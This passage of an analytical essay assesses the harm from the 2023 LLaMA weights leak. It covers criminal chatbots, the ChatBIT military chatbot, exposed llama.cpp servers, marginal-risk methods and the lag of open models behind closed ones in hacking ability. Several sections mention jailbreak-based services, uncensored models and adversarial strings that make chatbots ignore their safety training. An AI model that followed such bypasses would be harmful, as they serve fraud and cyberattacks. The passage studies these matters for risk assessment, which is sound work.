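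These figures understate how often criminals used open models. They cover only bots on the two websites, where people chose from a menu of models, so somebody running Pygmalion-13B at home would not be counted. Some of the 198 bots may also not have been made for crime. Lin and colleagues picked out bots whose descriptions a program had flagged as unsuitable for work, sent each one a set of malicious requests three times, and kept those that gave at least one usable answer. A bot made for erotica could easily pass. This may help explain why the bots they found on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary bots.

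The paid services give better evidence, because their sellers could use any model they liked. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14. They identified the models behind seven of them by reading the source code, watching network traffic, or training a classifier to recognise each model's answers. Three used GPT-3.5, three used older OpenAI models, and one, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Llama 2. The other two services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were collections of jailbreaks. None of the nine appears to have used the leaked LLaMA.

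A criminal in 2023 could get better results by paying OpenAI than by running a descendant of LLaMA. Two of OpenAI's older models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, answered malicious requests without a jailbreak and wrote better malicious code and phishing material than either Pygmalion-13B or the uncensored Llama 2.

But WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT depended on OpenAI's Davinci models, and they stopped working when the company retired both models on 4 January 2024. FreedomGPT and three services based on jailbreaks were still working in March 2024. The survival of the jailbreak services suggests that OpenAI could more easily withdraw an old model than stop people from tricking a current one.

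WormGPT, the most famous criminal chatbot of that year, did not use LLaMA either. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J and claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware data, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. WormGPT appeared in July 2023, four months after the leak, so the seller could have used LLaMA, a better model. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments made to its cryptocurrency addresses over less than two months. They also paid for access and never received it, and other buyers made the same complaint.

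The services that did work were not very impressive. None of the programs they wrote to exploit two known software flaws succeeded. In another test, 83 Americans judged which emails in a mixed set were phishing. They recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by the criminal chatbots and 69% of older ones written by people. The chatbots tended to demand account details or money straight away, while the human criminals more often tried to start a conversation.

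Participants judged the message alone, without seeing the sender's address or any links. They also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails. The human-written examples came from a security company's collection of real attacks and may have been better than average. Still, most of the chatbots in the comparison used OpenAI's models, so there is little reason to think that LLaMA would have written more convincing phishing emails in 2023.

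Lin and colleagues also looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks and found none, but their search could not have found much. They compared their samples with only 71 recent phishing emails and about 36,000 phishing pages, and searched a public database for exact copies of the malicious code. A chatbot's wording varies almost every time, so a criminal who had used the same service would probably have received different text and code.

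### The Chinese military chatbot

In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). ChatBIT was meant to answer questions using open-source intelligence, meaning information gathered from public sources. Some of the researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The team had described the work in a Chinese journal that June.

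Most coverage attributed ChatBIT to Meta's open releases because Reuters said the researchers had used "Llama 2 13B", which it said Meta had released in February 2023. Meta released the original, restricted LLaMA that February and did not release Llama 2 until July.

The evidence points to the original LLaMA as ChatBIT's base model. The abstract of the researchers' own paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), names the base as LLaMA-13B and compares ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had also built on the original LLaMA. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls the base Llama 2 but describes LLaMA-13B, a 13B model trained on one trillion tokens that Meta's researchers introduced in a February 2023 paper. Reuters, quoted in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for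 military use*, reported that the researchers used "an earlier" model.

ChatBIT is therefore a descendant of the model that leaked, and probably the most serious one on record. Its makers may not have used a leaked copy, however. Several of them worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology or Minzu University, and an academic there could have applied to Meta for access. But unofficial copies were easy to find, and Meta has said that any use of its models by the Chinese military is unauthorised. By the time the paper came out, anyone could also download the official Llama 2 in the same size.

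ChatBIT's abilities were probably modest. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 100,000 dialogue records, a fairly large number for fine-tuning and more than Stanford used for Alpaca or LMSYS for Vicuna. Joelle Pineau of Meta called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, but the comparison is misleading because those trillions are for the original training, which Meta had already done.

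The researchers' test method is a better reason for doubt. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B on BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will use more of the expected wording, whether or not it is right more often. Cheung gives one example in which ChatBIT correctly described a US Army laboratory and Vicuna did not, but a single example chosen by the developers is weak evidence that ChatBIT is more accurate.

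Reuters made the result sound more impressive by saying that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". The figure seems to come from LMSYS's claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a comparison in which GPT-4 was the judge rather than the opponent. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not say whether anyone had deployed it.

### State use of later Llama models

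Chinese researchers also worked with Llama 2, which they could download. A group at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a large defence company, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, while a second AI system handled moment-to-moment decisions. According to Cheung, the combination raised the jamming score by 25 to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, an arms manufacturer, studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Others wrote about using Llama to summarise police reports and search social media posts, including in the city of Yueqing.

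The military work broke Meta's ban on military use, but Meta could do little to enforce it. The cases come from published papers, most of which describe simulations or proposals. They are better evidence that Chinese defence researchers found Llama convenient than that it strengthened China's forces.

These researchers had other models to choose from. In June, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, as well as on Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists already worked closely with American ones.

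In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users, apparently in China, had asked for help debugging a program that monitored Western social media for posts critical of China. The program appeared to run on a Llama model. OpenAI would probably not have discovered the program if its developers had also used Llama for the debugging.

Propaganda is closer to what people feared in March 2023. Recorded Future reported later in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was using uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines to write articles. A commercial service would probably have produced better writing, but the company might have noticed and closed the network's account. Llama 3 avoided that risk, as would any of several other good open-weight models available by then.

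CopyCop is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because a thousand fake articles are of little use without readers. But it counts against Presser's view that people with bad intentions tend to lack talent and dedication. That may be true of petty criminals, but governments can hire capable people and give them as much time as they need.

### Exposed servers

Researchers have also seen private use through carelessly configured servers. llama.cpp can run as a server that accepts requests from other computers. If the owner leaves it open to the internet, strangers can find it and, with certain settings, read what people ask the model.

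UpGuard (2025), a security company, found about 400 exposed llama.cpp servers at any one time in March 2025, of which 117 revealed their users' prompts. Fifty of the 117 showed a standard test question about physics, and 44 had no prompt. Three were running long erotic role-plays, and UpGuard recorded the prompts on the two busiest of these every minute for 24 hours. It collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, five of which involved sex with fictional children aged seven to 12.

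Nearly all the messages UpGuard counted came from two servers, although the headline of WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) makes the leak sound widespread. The messages are not reliable evidence of how common such role-play is among people who run models at home. Someone who exposes a server by mistake may be quite different from someone who keeps a model on a laptop, and a role-play service with many users produces far more messages than a single hobbyist.

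The three role-play models had 70 or 72 billion parameters, so none of them could have been the leaked LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion. One model's name suggests its makers started from Llama 3.3, which Meta had released openly. The closer link to the leak is llama.cpp, which Gerganov wrote to run LLaMA.

Counts of these servers differ. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 4,234 llama.cpp servers on 20 April 2025, about ten times UpGuard's figure from the month before. That number came from a search by page title and port number on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It may include servers that had gone offline since FOFA last checked them, whereas UpGuard counted those exposed at a given moment. UpGuard also found about 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, nearly three times as many as two months earlier.

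In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys shared with Reuters the results of a larger study, which covered thousands of exposed servers over 293 days. Many of the servers ran versions of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). The researchers listed hacking, harassment, scams, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material among the potential uses.

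A server set up so that it could help with a scam has not necessarily been used for one. The researchers also warned that criminals could take over other people's exposed servers and use them to write spam or disinformation. The hobbyist who owned the server would then pay for the electricity, and investigators who traced the text would find the hobbyist instead of the criminals.

### Misuse that nobody records

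When someone uses ChatGPT for a crime, OpenAI has a record of the conversation and can search for similar ones. Companies and the police have used such records, along with users' confessions and complaints, to document a good deal of harm that did not require open weights. NPR reported that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence and to make fake sexual images of children. Some parents have alleged that chatbots encouraged their children to hurt themselves.

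A model running on a home computer sends its developer no record of how it is used. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an example of an uncensored Llama 2 responding to a request for a phishing email. If someone had made the same request on a private computer, only that person would have seen the response. Meta told Vice in March 2023 that it investigated suspected violations of the LLaMA licence, but it could not detect a violation unless somebody made it public.

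Nearly every case above came to light because somebody published or sold something, or made a mistake. Ortega ran his bot on a Discord server that journalists could join. ChatBIT's developers published a paper. Criminal services have to advertise to find customers, and the role-players UpGuard found had left a server open. A careful fraudster who runs a model at home and tells nobody would not appear in any of these studies, so the documented cases are a minimum.

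Within days of the leak, the sociologist Matt Salganik asked Kapoor and Narayanan whether malicious use might be harder to spot than students' cheating. He noted that biologists who count wild animals give extra weight to species that are hard to spot. In their published reply, Narayanan and Kapoor called this possible but implausible. Programs that detect machine-written text are unreliable on a single message but do much better on a large collection, and a criminal who worked hard enough to fool them might find it easier to write the messages by hand.

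This is a reasonable argument about whether a flood of machine-written scams would go unnoticed, but it does not help much in identifying which model wrote them. Lin and colleagues' classifier could tell six models apart with 87% precision, but they had trained it on thousands of answers to questions they chose themselves. An investigator looking at a phishing email does not know what the criminal typed, and there are now thousands of derivative models. Biologists can also estimate how many animals they miss, for example by tagging some and seeing how many turn up again, but nobody has a comparable estimate for crimes committed with a model on a private computer.

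The gap also distorts the comparison between open and closed models. OpenAI can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, and websites such as Poe show which model a bot uses. Closed models would therefore make up most of the documented cases even if criminals used both kinds equally. This bias has less effect on the paid services that Lin and colleagues studied, because they obtained the services first and then identified the models. Of the seven services whose model they identified, six ran on OpenAI's models. But a criminal with the skill to run a model privately had little need to buy one of those services.

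Kapoor and Narayanan's test is therefore only partly conclusive. In the few months they had in mind, the public record contained hateful chatbots, clumsy dating messages and sexual role-play, but no known fraud or phishing campaign that used LLaMA. A very large campaign would probably have left victims and attracted investigators, even if they could not identify the model. Smaller campaigns could have gone unnoticed, and a victim who reported a convincing email in 2023 would have had no reason to suspect that LLaMA wrote it.

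## What would have happened without the leak

Some of the people who misused the leaked LLaMA could have done much the same with an older model, and others would have had to wait only a few months for a newer one. Counting what people did with leaked copies therefore overstates the leak's direct effect. It also leaves out any harm that people later did with other models because the leak had given them better software or encouraged companies to release more. Release dates, test scores and some arithmetic help narrow down what would have happened without the leak.

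### Counterfactual harm and marginal risk

The counterfactual harm of the leak is the harm that occurred with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If h₁(t) is the harm per month at time t in the real world, and h₀(t) is the harm per month in a world without the leak, then

H = ∫ [h₁(t) − h₀(t)] dt

The leak's effect is the difference each month between what happened and what would have happened without it, added up over the months. Suppose that scammers using LLaMA defrauded ten people a month and would have defrauded eight without it. If an equally good free model came out four and a half months after the leak and removed the difference, the leak would account for nine victims. Those four and a half months are the lead time, the period in which the leak gave people something they could not otherwise have had.

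In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security for comparisons like this. They use it to estimate marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. The analyst picks one kind of misuse, describes who would commit it and how, and works out how common it already is and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make it worse, asks how easily people could defend themselves against the increase, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

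Phishing in 2023 would probably have been much the same without the leak. Scammers already sent enormous numbers of emails, and mail providers already filtered them, whether a person or a program had written them. There is little evidence that LLaMA added to the problem, since most of the criminal chatbots that researchers identified ran on OpenAI's models. Improved filters would work against emails from any model. This conclusion assumes that unrecorded misuse resembled the recorded cases.

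The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and people from Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which also publish models, so several had an interest in the answer. But their method can count against open models. They judged that open image generators had greatly worsened the problem of fake sexual images, because anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person. They judged the added risk from programs that search software for security flaws to be low, but that was in February 2024, well before the rise in AI-assisted hacking in late 2026. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out parts of the analysis needed to show an added risk.

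Marginal risk is usually estimated when a model is released, but it can change quickly afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a model's risks depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities. On 3 March 2023, the leaked files were of little use to somebody with an ordinary laptop. Ten days later, llama.cpp had made them usable on one, without any further training of the model.

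### The moving baseline

NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, used this method in July 2024 when it recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. It counted a risk as marginal only if three conditions held: open models posed more of it than closed models; large models posed more of it than small ones, such as those with fewer than ten billion parameters, or other technology like search engines; and future open models would add to the risk from those already released.

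Under the last condition, a leak makes the next release look safer. Once LLaMA was available by torrent, Llama 2 added less to what people could download than it would have if LLaMA had stayed private. But NTIA said that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model was out. Even with perfect forecasts of a model's performance, it wrote, quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024).

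Most criticism of marginal risk concerns this choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains that if developers compare each model with the riskiest one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog, and recommends first setting a fixed limit on the risk society will tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". Companies still have a reason to prefer a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed one could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

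The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects to marginal-risk arguments on moral grounds, saying that a laboratory that is careless with dangerous viruses is not excused because another laboratory is careless too. This is a good argument against using marginal risk to justify a release, but counterfactuals can still be used to measure what a past event caused. The right baseline for that measurement is the world just before the leak, along with everything that would have followed without it.

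Two other points from this debate do affect the measurement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added harm in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By the same reasoning, if LLaMA tripled a very small number of hateful chatbots, that could matter less than a 1% rise in fraud. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the Oxford-based research group GovAI, observes that some harms grow with the number of users, even if an equally risky product already exists. GPT-J could produce hate speech before LLaMA, but LLaMA could still have added to the total if it attracted many more people to run models at home.

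### Three worlds to compare with

"Without the leak" can mean at least three things, and the harm to blame on the leak differs greatly between them.

In one scenario, Meta restricts LLaMA as it did, but nobody leaks the weights. The paper and the code are public, and approved researchers can build on the weights, but most hobbyists cannot. Comparing this scenario with what happened isolates the effect of the leak.

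In another scenario, Meta keeps LLaMA to itself and publishes nothing about it. University groups have to build on weaker models, and other developers do not learn from Meta's paper how good a small model can become with enough training. The difference from the real world is larger here because it reflects the effect of Meta's decision to release LLaMA at all. That decision is closest to what the two senators complained about in their letter to Meta.

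Meta could also have let everyone download LLaMA on 24 February. Companies could then have built products on it if the licence allowed, and hobbyists would have avoided the delay of about a week that Meta's restrictions caused. Compared with an open release, the leak did no harm and may have led to slightly less misuse.

The estimates below use the first of these worlds, in which LLaMA stays restricted, unless they name another.

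### Models that could have replaced LLaMA

Several developers released models in the following months that could have served some of the same people. The table gives their average scores on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and the American law-school entrance test. The scores come from the paper *Llama 2* (2023), which tested the models on the same questions.

| Model | Parameters | Weights freely available | AGIEval score (%) |
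|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7B | March 2023, leaked | 23.9 |
| LLaMA | 13B | March 2023, leaked | 33.9 |
| LLaMA | 33B | March 2023, leaked | 41.7 |
| LLaMA | 65B | March 2023, leaked | 47.6 |
| Pythia | up to 12B | by April 2023 | not tested |
| MPT | 7B | early May 2023 | 23.5 |
| Falcon | 40B | late May 2023 | 37.0 |
| OpenLLaMA | 7B and 13B | June 2023 | not tested |
| MPT | 30B | June 2023 | 33.8 |
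| Llama 2 | 7B | 18 July 2023 | 29.3 |
| Llama 2 | 13B | 18 July 2023 | 39.1 |

EleutherAI made Pythia mainly to study how models change during training. It trained the largest version on about 300 billion tokens, less than a third of the number used for LLaMA-13B, so Pythia was probably not a close substitute. MPT came from MosaicML, a start-up that sold training services, and Falcon from a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. Two researchers at Berkeley built OpenLLaMA as a copy of LLaMA that anyone could use commercially, training it on an open recreation of the data described in Meta's paper.

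MPT-7B appeared about nine weeks after the leak and scored almost the same as LLaMA-7B, but the test was too hard to show which of two small models is better at writing a story or holding a conversation. Most of the questions have four or five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 to 25%, and neither model scored much higher. On the SAT's English reading questions, LLaMA-7B scored 33.0% with the passage and 32.5% without it, so it seems to have made little use of the passage. MPT-7B scored lower with the passage than without it.

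Falcon-40B, a better model than LLaMA-13B, was available by late May, about 12 weeks after the leak. But it had three times as many parameters and needed about 22 GB of memory even at 4.5 bits per weight, compared with about 7 GB for LLaMA-13B. Without the leak, people with ordinary gaming cards would have had to wait for a good model of LLaMA-13B's size. Llama 2-13B, which beat LLaMA-13B by five points, was released on 18 July, so the leak gave them a lead of 137 days, counting from The Verge's date for it. OpenLLaMA-13B may have shortened this lead by a month, since its reported results were comparable to LLaMA's.

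Without the leak, owners of the best gaming cards would have waited longest for a comparable model. LLaMA-33B fitted on a 24 GB card at 4 bits, and no other model in the table that fitted on the same card matched its score. Meta had also trained a 34B Llama 2, which scored 43.4%, but held it back in July. The French start-up Mistral released its first model, Mistral-7B, on 27 September. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), it beat Llama 2-13B on every benchmark tested and LLaMA-33B in reasoning, mathematics and programming. The leak therefore gave these users a lead of up to 208 days. People with enough hardware for LLaMA-65B could switch to the 70B Llama 2 in July.

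The lead time also depends on what someone wanted to do. It was zero for people who needed short factual answers, because they already had Flan-T5-XXL, which beat LLaMA-13B on MMLU. It was also zero for scammers willing to use OpenAI's models. The full lead time applies mainly to people who wanted long, fluent text from a model that no company could monitor, such as those who used LLaMA for sexual role-play.

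### Whether the leak hastened its own replacements

These dates understate the lead time if the leak caused some of the replacements to appear sooner, because without the leak people would have waited longer for them.

The leak probably had little effect on when developers trained the open models released after it. Falcon-40B's training began in December 2022, before anyone outside Meta had LLaMA, and Llama 2's began in January 2023. MosaicML released MPT-7B so soon after the leak that most of the preparation must have come earlier. Meta's licence probably influenced MPT and OpenLLaMA more than the leak did, because it left businesses wanting a model they could legally build on. The licence would have had that effect without the leak.

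The leak could more easily have changed a decision to publish, as it may have done with Llama 2. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers some indirect evidence from 86 models, whose developers were less likely to publish a model's weights the further ahead it was of the best open model. For each ten points of lead on MMLU, the chance of an open release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. Without LLaMA-65B, the best open score on Meta's list would have been Flan-T5-XXL's 55.1 instead of 63.4. By Habibi's figures, a new model of the same quality would then have been eight or nine percentage points less likely to be open. This is a correlation across many companies, so it is weak evidence about Meta in particular, but it suggests that one open model makes the next more likely.

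If Meta had released Llama 2 three months later, LLaMA-13B's lead time would have grown by less than three months, to 208 days, because Mistral-7B would have arrived first. LLaMA-65B's lead time could have grown to at most about 280 days, because Mistral released a larger model, Mixtral, on 8 December.

This assumes that Mistral would have existed anyway, which seems likely. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-wrote the LLaMA paper and left Meta in spring 2023 to start the company. They already knew how to train a strong small model and did not need the leaked weights. The excitement over LLaMA may have helped them raise money, but much of that excitement came from the paper, from Alpaca and Vicuna, and from ChatGPT.

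If Meta had never published anything about LLaMA, this list of replacements would look different. OpenLLaMA would have had nothing to copy, MosaicML would have had no famous small model to match, and Lample and Lacroix would have had a less impressive result to show investors. Falcon, whose training had already begun, might have been the best open model for some time. Meta's release of LLaMA therefore probably gave open models a longer head start than the leak did.

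### How likely a leak was

So far the comparison has assumed that removing this leak would have left LLaMA restricted. Someone else might have leaked it instead. If n people each have an independent chance p of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 4,000 recipients reported by The New York Times had a 0.1% chance of leaking LLaMA, the chance of at least one leak was about 98% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰). Meta would almost certainly have lost control of the weights even with recipients this trustworthy.

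Nobody knows the true value of p, and 0.1% is only an illustration. At 0.01%, the chance of a leak falls to 33%. Researchers may also have had similar attitudes to the licence, in which case their choices were not independent. If everyone's risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%, the chance of a leak was about 51%. But the leak came only a week after the announcement, which makes a very low risk hard to believe.

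Having far fewer recipients would have made a leak much less likely. With 100 recipients at 0.1% each, the chance of a leak is just under 10%. But removing one person from the list of 4,000 lowers the chance by less than 0.002 percentage points. By a strictly marginal calculation, each approval was therefore harmless, even though together they made a leak nearly certain. A commenter on the essay *marginal risk is bs* made the same point about companies racing to build dangerous AI. In the commenter's example, a third company raises the chance of disaster by only 2.9 percentage points, because the first two have already brought it to 86%.

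By this calculation, the leaker can also be blamed for less. Suppose the 0.1% is each person's risk of leaking over a year. Then 4,000 people would produce about four leaks a year, and without llamanon the next would have come after about three months on average. The release of Llama 2 would have ended the wait after 137 days anyway. On average, then, llamanon gave people access about 71 days earlier than they would otherwise have had it, rather than the full 137.

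Companies that kept their weights on their own servers have been better at preventing leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. Meta's decision to send out thousands of complete copies probably mattered more than which recipient broke the agreement.

### A sample estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the harm without AI, from historical rates and expert judgement, and then estimating what AI adds. Nobody has reliable historical rates for the harm people do with models run on home computers. The numbers below, except the lead times, are therefore invented and only show how the parts of an estimate fit together. One unit is the harm people did with leaked copies of LLaMA in an average month of spring 2023.

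With a lead time of four and a half months, and half of the misuse that would have been impossible or too much trouble with other models, the leak directly caused 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 units.

The second part comes from software such as llama.cpp, which people went on using with other models. Suppose the leak made home use develop one month sooner. Each month's harm would then equal what the world without the leak would reach a month later. When the two worlds' totals are compared, almost everything cancels, leaving one extra month of harm at the most recent level. If harm from home-run models has grown to ten units a month by late 2026, developing one month sooner in 2023 has added ten units, more than four times the direct harm.

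The same calculation applies to the leak's effect on company policy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leak brought Llama 2 forward by three months, and that a tenth of today's harm depends on Meta's releases. This adds 0.5 × 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 units, for a total of 13.75. Part of this may be double counting, since an earlier Llama 2 would also have encouraged people to write better software.

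The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tried | Resulting total (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 4.5 months | 2.1 to 6.8 months | 12.6 to 14.9 |
| Direct misuse without a substitute | 50% | 20% to 80% | 12.4 to 15.1 |
| Chance that the leak hastened Llama 2 | 50% | 10% to 80% | 12.6 to 14.7 |
| Head start for home software | 1 month | 0 to 3 months | 3.8 to 33.8 |
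| Harm per month from home-run models today | 10 units | 3 to 30 units | 5.7 to 36.8 |

The present level of harm affects the total most, followed closely by the head start for software. The lead time, the only input based on actual dates, has little effect. The ranges are invented too, but the pattern would hold for most reasonable choices, because the direct harm ended in 2023, while a head start keeps adding to the total as long as harm grows.

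That depends on the head start lasting. Thousands of programmers became interested in open models during 2023 and might have caught up by the end of the year even without the leak. In that case, the difference is one extra month at the level of late 2023. If that level was two units, the software part falls from ten units to two. I find this more plausible than a permanent head start, because Gerganov already had most of what he needed to write llama.cpp, and Llama 2 would have given him plenty of users in July.

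A fair estimate would also subtract the benefits. Habibi tried to measure one benefit by comparing the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 programmers who worked on unrelated projects. After LLaMA's release, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the other group's, depending on the method. It dipped in the first week, perhaps because people were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks.

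Habibi counted from Meta's announcement on 24 February, so the figure combines the effects of the paper, the approved copies and the leak. Researchers' activity was already rising, and the release of GPT-4 on 14 March may also have contributed. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, in the days before GPT-4 came out. In public code, the increase was clear only among academics, who were the most likely to get LLaMA from Meta. Much of the benefit to research would therefore probably have occurred without the leak.

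Some research on open models helped both companies trying to fix weaknesses in their chatbots and people trying to exploit them. Kapoor and colleagues list work by Zou and others, who used open models to find strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The strings also worked on closed models. Home users gained privacy and independence from large companies, benefits that are hard to compare with harms such as fraud or harassment.

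If the leak brought forward the benefits of running models at home as well as the harms, the size of the head start cannot determine whether the leak was good or bad overall. The estimate gives 2.75 units of net good if benefits are 20% greater than harms in every part of it, and 2.75 units of net harm if they are 20% smaller. Whether the leak was good overall then depends mostly on whether people running models at home do more good than harm today. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

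## What the case says about leaks of stronger models

The LLaMA leak caused little recorded harm, partly because the model was not very capable. The harm from a leak also depends on how soon people can get an equally good model elsewhere, what hardware the leaked model needs, what safeguards are built into its weights, and who obtains it. By late 2026 models were far more capable, but the largest ones were also much harder to run at home.

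### What a leaked model could do now

In 2023 the criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested failed to exploit two known software flaws, although most of the chatbots ran on OpenAI's models. In October 2026 a free model did much harder work. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the attacks cost about $1,000 each and needed one click from the victim. Firefox's programmers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack before the update arrives.

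Longer attacks are still difficult for open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, stalled at around step 11. Unlike many real networks, the simulated one had nobody defending it.

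Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The criminals used automated hacking tools, originally written to test an organisation's own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to models without permission. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used each source, so its report does not show how much of the rise depended on open weights.

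The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools were easy to detect, but they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials had said that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

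The attacks also weaken Presser's argument that misusing a language model takes talent and dedication. A LLaMA user had to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer, whereas an agent can write a script, run it, read the error message and try again. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that AI agents had made some hacking possible for novices, although installing an agent could still daunt people without technical skills.

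The strongest models can do more than any of this. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built. The exercise had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). We can't tell from LLaMA's record what thousands of strangers would do with the weights of a model like that.

### How long a leaked model would stay ahead

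The lead time of a new leak would depend on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a longer gap on those whose questions are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more realistic.

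*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open model's weights came out with the date a closed model first reached the same score. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had a similar score. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

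The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI put it at four to seven months for two models it tested in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry reports a similar result for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
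| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 months |
| AISI | hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lead time of a leak also depends on the age of the leaked model. If G is the gap and a is the time since the model's public release, then

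lead time = G − a

If the gap is four months, a model that leaks three months after its release gives people a lead of one month, and a model that leaks three months before its planned release gives them a lead of seven months. If someone had leaked Fable 5.1 on the day Anthropic released it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have ended the lead after 64 days, compared with 137 days for LLaMA-13B.

LLaMA's lead was short for its time because Meta's model was well behind the best closed ones. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into a score on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7 and the largest Llama 2 got 39.9. By its measure, open models did not close that gap until July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. A leak of OpenAI's weights in spring 2023 would therefore have given people a much longer lead than the LLaMA leak did.

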